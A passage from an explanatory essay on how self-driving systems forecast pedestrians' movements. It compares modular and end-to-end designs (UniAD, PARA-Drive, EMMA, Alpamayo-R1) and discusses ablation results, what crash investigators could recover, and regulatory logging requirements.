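Here *e*ₜ is the latest forecast error and *k* is a value between the normal error and the error expected in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose the normal error is 0.3 metres, the error in unfamiliar conditions is 0.5 metres, *k* is 0.4, and the system checks one error per second. In familiar traffic the total keeps falling back toward zero. In unfamiliar traffic it grows by about 0.1 per second and reaches an alarm threshold of 1 after ten seconds. A vehicle moving at 25 mph travels 112 metres in that time. A lower threshold gives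 an earlier alarm but more false ones.

Prediction errors also vary in familiar traffic, for instance between a quiet road and a busy junction, and engineers seldom know in advance how large the errors will be somewhere new. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) proposes a detector that accounts for this variation and does not require advance knowledge of the errors in new conditions. Such a detector cannot protect the first person whose movements are predicted wrongly, because it relies on errors that have already happened.

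A company doesn't need a detector to know that it is entering a new city, so it can set lower speeds there until it has local data. With the braking and delay assumed earlier, slowing from 25 to 15 mph shortens the prediction horizon a vehicle needs from about 3.1 to 2.0 seconds, which leaves less time for the forecast to go wrong.

### Evidence from commercial expansion

Waymo has grown to about 15 cities and Baidu claims 30, which shows that developers can adapt their systems to new places. The expansion doesn't show how much worse the forecasts were at first in each new city or how much local data the companies needed. Baidu's tests in London are a particularly hard case, because traffic there keeps left, while its driverless services in Shenzhen and Dubai operate where traffic keeps right.

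The experiments with PIE, nuScenes and Moscow data cannot fill this gap because they used research models. A company may have trained its commercial forecaster on far more driving data, and it can correct the forecaster before carrying passengers. An independent test would need access to the forecaster or its logged predictions.

Crash rates are a poor substitute for forecast errors in a city's first months because there are too few crashes. At an illustrative rate of one injury crash per million miles, 100 vehicles that each drive 100 miles a day would have about one such crash in 90 days. A company could provide much better evidence by running the same software version in a city it already serves and in a new one, before training it on data from the new city, and publishing the forecast errors and missed crossings for both. Waymo and Zoox have opened services to employees first, which limits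 who rides in the vehicles, but the vehicles still encounter local pedestrians from the first day.

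## End-to-end driving models and explicit prediction

Some end-to-end driving models forecast other road users' movements as a separate output, some forecast only during training, and some leave forecasting out. If a driving system does not produce forecasts, engineers have none to compare between cities, and investigators cannot reconstruct a crash the way the NTSB did in Tempe.

### One pedestrian in three designs

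Suppose a woman is hurrying toward the kerb, looking at a bus about to leave from the other side of the road. In a system of separate modules, detection and tracking reduce her to a list entry with a box, a class and a velocity. The forecaster takes the list and a map, and returns several possible paths with probabilities. If the list has no field for where she is looking, the forecaster cannot account for her looking at the bus. Developers also usually train such forecasters on boxes that people have checked, but a vehicle on the road has to use unchecked ones.

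*Planning-Oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023) introduced *UniAD*, a research model that keeps a forecasting part but connects it to the other parts differently. It represents each road user by a query, a set of learned numbers that it updates with each new set of camera images. The forecasting part relates the woman's query to those of other road users, to the map and to likely destinations, and predicts several paths for her. Another part predicts which cells of a grid seen from above will be occupied at each future moment. The ego vehicle has its own query, which the forecasting part processes with the others. Because the parts pass numbers to one another, training can adjust every part to improve the planned path. If drivers in the recordings slowed for people running to catch a bus, the model can learn to include in her query whatever in the images indicates that she is running for one.

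UniAD then adjusts its planned path to lower a cost which, apart from a constant factor, is

cost = *λ*₁ × (distance from the original path) + *λ*₂ × Σ e^(−*d*² / 2*σ*²)

Here *d* is the distance from a point on the path to a nearby cell that the forecast marks as occupied at that moment, and the two *λ*s are weights. With an illustrative *σ* of 1 metre, an occupied cell 1 metre away adds 0.61 to the sum, one 2 metres away adds 0.14, and one 3 metres away adds 0.01. If the forecast puts the woman in the lane in two seconds' time, the adjustment moves the path's two-second point sideways or back toward the vehicle, and moving it back makes the vehicle slow down.

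*EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a Waymo research model that can plan without predicting the woman's movements. The model is built on Gemini, Google's multimodal language model. It receives camera images, a route command such as "go straight" and the vehicle's recent positions, and it writes the vehicle's future positions as text. If drivers slowed in similar scenes in the training data, those positions will be closer together, meaning the vehicle slows, but the output won't include the woman's future positions. With other prompts, the model can list the pedestrians it detects or describe what they are doing before it plans.

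### Removing the forecasting part

UniAD's developers trained versions with and without the intermediate parts and tested them on recorded driving from nuScenes, so the results are open-loop. A collision here means that the planned path overlaps someone's recorded position:

| Trained together with the planner | Average error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 1.13 m | 0.77% |
| Tracking, map and path forecasts | 1.01 m | 0.72% |
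| Tracking, map, path and occupancy forecasts | 1.00 m | 0.43% |
| The same tasks, each with its own separate output | 1.15 m | 0.94% |

Path forecasts, together with tracking and the map, reduced the error but hardly changed the collision rate. Most of the reduction in collisions came with occupancy. The last row suggests that the connections between the tasks matter as well as the tasks themselves.

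*PARA-Drive* (2024), which rearranges UniAD's parts, casts doubt on some of this. It reports that UniAD's collision scoring left out pedestrians. The scoring also used a coarse grid and ignored the car's heading, so it recorded false collisions for 0.38% of the paths human drivers had taken. With those two faults corrected, UniAD's collision rate was 0.08%, and adding pedestrians raised it to 0.40%. The original results therefore provide little evidence about how forecasting helps a vehicle avoid pedestrians.

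With the corrected scoring, removing UniAD's final path adjustment, which is meant to avoid collisions, lowered its collision rate from 0.40% to 0.16%. *PARA-Drive* explains that the adjustment often produced zigzag paths near groups of objects. Occupancy forecasting seems to have helped UniAD mainly during training.

*PARA-Drive* tested this more directly with a planner that reads only the features shared by all the parts, a learned overhead picture of the scene, and receives no forecasts. These tests were also open-loop:

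| Version | Average error | Collision rate | Leaves the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all tasks | 0.57 m | 0.20% | 0.3% |
| Not trained on path forecasting | 0.86 m | 0.60% | 4.1% |
| Not trained on occupancy forecasting | 0.82 m | 0.64% | 4.2% |
| Not trained on path forecasting, but the planner also receives occupancy features | 0.60 m | 0.25% | 0.8% |
| Not trained on occupancy forecasting, but the planner also receives path-forecast features | 0.55 m | 0.14% | 0.4% |

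The collision rate tripled when the model was trained without path forecasting. The share of paths that left the road rose even more, although staying on the road depends little on where other people are going, so learning to forecast apparently improves the shared features in general. After training, a developer can switch the forecasting parts off without changing the planned path, or run them only occasionally for safety checks. With only the planner and the shared features running, the model was 2.77 times as fast as UniAD.

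The collision rates are based on few collisions. In 686 harder frames, mostly turns and lane changes, UniAD and the final PARA-Drive model each had a collision rate of about 0.7% at three seconds, or roughly five collisions. The amount of training data may matter more. nuScenes provides 18,686 training examples, while Hwang and colleagues trained EMMA on up to 24 million from Waymo's own driving, about 1,300 times as many. A model trained on that much data may learn from the vehicle's path alone what a model with less data learns from forecasting.

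Other ablations also give mixed results. *SparseDrive* (2024) compared a version that forecasts and plans in parallel to one that forecasts first and then plans. The sequential version, which ignores the ego vehicle's effect on other road users, made worse forecasts and had more collisions. *MAP* (2025) found that disabling the outputs of some of its baseline's modules made little difference to planning, and suggests that the baseline did not use them effectively. *MAP*'s own design dropped tracking, path forecasting and occupancy forecasting, but its developers plan to restore some of these to improve collision avoidance.

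In *NAVSIM*'s short simulations, models that forecast showed no clear advantage. UniAD scored 83.4 and PARA-Drive 84.0. TransFuser, an older model that trains on tasks such as mapping and object detection but not on forecasting, also scored 84.0. PARA-Drive trained on 80 graphics processors for three days, while TransFuser needed one processor for one day.

Closed-loop evidence is scarcer. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) noted that nobody had yet demonstrated UniAD in a closed-loop test, and *DriveTransformer* (2025) makes the same criticism of PARA-Drive. *UnsDrive* (2026) reports a closed-loop ablation in which adding information about occupied space clearly improved driving in simulated mines. That supports giving a planner an explicit representation of the space around it, but mines are a poor test of forecasting pedestrians. A better experiment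 would remove only the forecasting part from a model trained on a large dataset, then compare how the two versions drive among simulated pedestrians who react to the vehicle.

### What the companies say about their systems

According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's vehicles now use a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) trained end to end. They do not run EMMA as Hwang and colleagues described it. That version could not use lidar or radar, processed at most four frames at a time and needed more computing power than conventional models.

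As Waymo described it in December 2025, its driving system is closer to UniAD than to EMMA. The components pass learned numerical representations to one another, and Waymo trains them together. The model also outputs explicit descriptions of objects and road layouts, which the company uses to check planned paths, run simulations and score driving. The vehicle runs a smaller model that learns from a larger one.

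In August 2026 Waymo argued that a model that goes straight from pixels to steering commands risks "black box failures", because it is hard to understand how the model reaches a decision. The company described its own validation layer as a separate, AI-based system that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. This check is less independent if it relies on forecasts from the system that proposes the paths. According to the 2025 account, the component that predicts other road users' behaviour and generates the vehicle's paths also supplies signals for validating them. If that component predicts that the woman will stay on the kerb, and the validation layer relies on the same prediction, both may classify a path close to her as safe.

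Tesla's *Article 39*, a page supporting the company's application for European approval of its driver-assistance system, lists "anticipatory behavior" among the properties that emerge when the system's network learns to imitate good human driving. On that account, the car slows for the woman because careful drivers slowed in similar scenes. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, has said the system can also learn subtle value judgments from examples, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. The British company Wayve also builds its system around a single foundation model, Understanding AI reports.

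*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a driving model from Nvidia, which makes chips and software for other companies' vehicles. The model uses images from several cameras and the vehicle's recent movement to write a short explanation, then plans a path for about the next six seconds. The whole calculation takes 99 milliseconds, in which a vehicle at 25 mph travels 1.1 metres. Nvidia has tested the model on city streets.

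### Reasons stated in words

When asked, EMMA can also generate an explanation before the path. It describes the scene, the positions of important road users and their behaviour, then gives a driving decision. In one of Hwang and colleagues' examples, the text describes a pedestrian standing on the pavement, looking toward the road and "maybe preparing to cross the street". This predicts the pedestrian's intention in words, without a probability or a time.

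Generating reasons improved EMMA's planned paths by up to 6.7% in open-loop tests on Waymo's own data. The improvement was 3.0% when the model generated only its driving decision, 1.5% when it only listed the important road users, and 5.7% when it did both. Adding a description of those road users' behaviour, the only part of the reasoning that covers intentions, raised the improvement from 5.7% to 6.7%. Describing the scene did not improve the paths.

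The driving decision is also unusual as a reason, because it summarises the path the model is about to produce. Hwang and colleagues generated its training labels automatically from the recorded driver's current speed and the speeds one and three seconds later. If the driver held a steady speed for a second and then slowed, the label was "Keep speed, then brake." Learning to write this summary first may help the model plan, but the summary doesn't explain why the vehicle should brake.

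Hwang and colleagues found that it made no significant difference whether EMMA wrote its reasons before or after the path. Text written afterwards cannot have influenced the path. They also acknowledge that the model's outputs are often consistent with one another but not guaranteed to be. EMMA might write that a pedestrian may be about to cross and still plan to keep its speed. A faster version without the stated reasons still produced only three plans per second, so a vehicle at 25 mph would travel 3.7 metres between plans.

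*Alpamayo-R1* criticises earlier training data for giving vague reasons, such as "sunny weather", and for using labels written with the whole video in view, which can refer to events that had not yet happened. Its own labels link a specific decision to evidence available at the time. Nvidia then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to make the reasons and paths agree, and reports a 37% gain in consistency. How often they still disagree depends on the starting level as well as the gain. A rise from 60% to 82% would leave 18% of the reasons inconsistent with the path, while a rise from 70% to 96%, also a gain of about 37%, would leave 4%.

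Nvidia reported that in closed-loop simulation, its Alpamayo-R1 model left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters than a model that produced only a path. Some of the improvement may come from the additional training rather than from the reasons the model produces.

Consistency between a model's stated reason and its path also doesn't show that the reason caused the path, since a model can learn to write explanations that suit whatever path it was going to choose. If the model writes its reason first, a tester could replace "the pedestrian may cross" with "the pedestrian is waiting for a friend" and see whether the path changes. If it stays the same, the model isn't using the sentence. The tester could also edit the pedestrian out of the images, which should change both the reason and the path.

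### Arguments for dropping explicit prediction

Uber's software in Tempe discarded Herzberg's tracking history when it reclassified her, and it did not include crossing away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. An end-to-end model without an object list can avoid both faults because it has no fixed classes or hand-written goals. But it can still fail to predict a crossing away from a crosswalk if its training data contains few examples. Uber's engineers could find the missing goal in their design and add it, while engineers working on an end-to-end model would have to discover the gap through testing and then collect examples.

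Joint training can also make planning less sensitive to forecasting mistakes. In one scene from the UniAD paper, the model misjudged some objects' headings and missed other objects, yet still planned a reasonable path. But most of its failures involved unusual cases such as large trucks and trailers, much like the bus and the towed pickup in Cruise's and Waymo's recalls.

Another advantage is that EMMA's planner needs no human labelling, because its only training label is the path the recorded vehicle took, which every drive supplies. Its performance was still improving when Hwang and colleagues had trained it on all 24 million examples.

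### Arguments for keeping it

An explicit forecast separates the probability that someone will cross from the harm of being wrong. EMMA's path selection shows what can happen without that separation. In some tests, Hwang and colleagues had the model generate up to 24 possible paths and kept the one closest on average to all the others. Suppose 20 of them keep the vehicle's speed and four brake for the woman. The rule would choose a path that keeps the speed because most of the paths do, although even a small chance that she will cross can justify slowing. The share of paths that brake reflects how often human drivers might brake in such a scene, not how likely she is to cross.

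It is also easier to keep track of hidden people with an explicit memory. A tracker can keep someone on its list after a van hides her, whereas a model that processes only four frames may retain no information about her. Larger models with longer memories could reduce this disadvantage.

A separate safety layer needs a forecast of where people may go, which it can take from the main model or compute itself. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate, or produce false outputs. If so, an independent forecaster, even one that assumes people keep a constant velocity, would be a useful check because it is unlikely to make all the same mistakes, and the main model wouldn't have to forecast anything. This is a reason to have an explicit forecast somewhere in the vehicle, but it leaves open whether the planner should use it.

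### What an investigator would have

After a crash, the evidence about the woman would depend on the design, assuming that the company had saved all of its system's outputs:

| Design | What the log could show about her | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Separate modules | Her position, class and predicted paths, as the planner received them | What the sensors captured but the list left out |
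| Joint training with a forecasting part | Her predicted paths and forecast occupancy | Whether the planned path depended on them |
| Path only | Only her image in the camera recordings | Whether the model registered her and where it expected her to go |
| Path with a stated reason | A description of what she was doing | Whether the description influenced the path |

Without Uber's prediction log, the NTSB would have known that the test car kept going, but not that its software had predicted that a bicycle would continue up the next lane. A log can also mislead, because the planner may not use the logged predictions. PARA-Drive's planner never receives the output of its forecasting part. If that part predicted that the woman would cross and the vehicle drove on, an investigator might wrongly conclude that the planner had received the forecast and failed to act on it.

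In one of its published errors, EMMA planned to pass a motorbike with too little room. The motorbike then moved further right, which made the path safe. When a model produces only a path, its output doesn't show whether it had predicted such a movement or given too little weight to the motorbike.

Investigators could try to recover a forecast from the model's internal numbers. They would train a small decoder, called a probe, on many other scenes to predict where pedestrians went next, then apply it to the moments before the crash. PARA-Drive shows that this is technically possible, because its forecasting parts use the same features as its planner. But PARA-Drive was trained to make those features useful for forecasting, and a model trained only to plan may not contain the same information.

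An accurate probe could still mislead investigators about whether the driving model itself predicts what the woman will do. If the model's internal numbers contain her position and velocity, the probe can learn to extend her movement in a straight line, so the forecast would come from the probe rather than the model. Investigators could check for this by comparing the probe with one that receives only positions and velocities. To test whether the planner uses the information, they would also need to alter the internal numbers so that the decoded forecast changes from "waits" to "crosses", and see whether the vehicle plans to slow.

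Researchers can also map the parts of an image that affect a model's output. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) did this for a model that drives with one camera in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, highlighting the regions that mattered for its decisions about important road users. Such a map could indicate that the model had responded to the woman, but not whether it had predicted that she would stop.

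Rerunning the model may be more informative than either method. Investigators could feed it the recorded images, then the same images with the woman removed, moved further back or turned away. If removing her leaves the planned path unchanged, she had no effect on it. If the vehicle slows when she faces the road but not when she faces away, the model responds to signs of intention, even if nobody can extract a forecast from it. These tests require the original sensor data, the exact software version and any random values the model used. The edited images must also look realistic, or the model may react to flaws in the editing.

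### What regulators ask for

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires vehicles to record events such as the system being switched on, a request for the driver to take over and the start of an emergency manoeuvre. It does not require them to save their forecasts of what other road users will do. Regulators can ask for more in individual investigations. After the Santa Monica crash, NHTSA requested Waymo's forecasts, which Waymo's design can provide.

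Tesla argues in its European application that its method of choosing a path is "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". The company requests five exemptions from UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver-assistance systems. The exemptions would let the car start manoeuvres without asking the driver to hold the wheel, carry them out even when the driver seems inattentive, corner harder, and exceed the detected speed limit to match traffic. None of the exemptions concerns how the software predicts other people's movements.

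As evidence, Tesla offers outcome measures, such as collisions and emergency braking, and more than 230,000 scenario tests in six European cities. The car passed 99.7% of the crosswalk tests, and Tesla reports no safety-critical events. These are Tesla's own tests of a system that a driver must supervise. A pass doesn't show whether the car slowed because it anticipated a crossing or only because someone had already stepped out.

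A regulator that requests forecasts, as NHTSA did from Waymo, would get none from a company whose model doesn't make them. Requiring companies to keep the sensor data from before a crash and a working copy of the software would apply to every design and let investigators run their own tests. But companies would have to store much more data and give outsiders access to software they treat as a trade secret.
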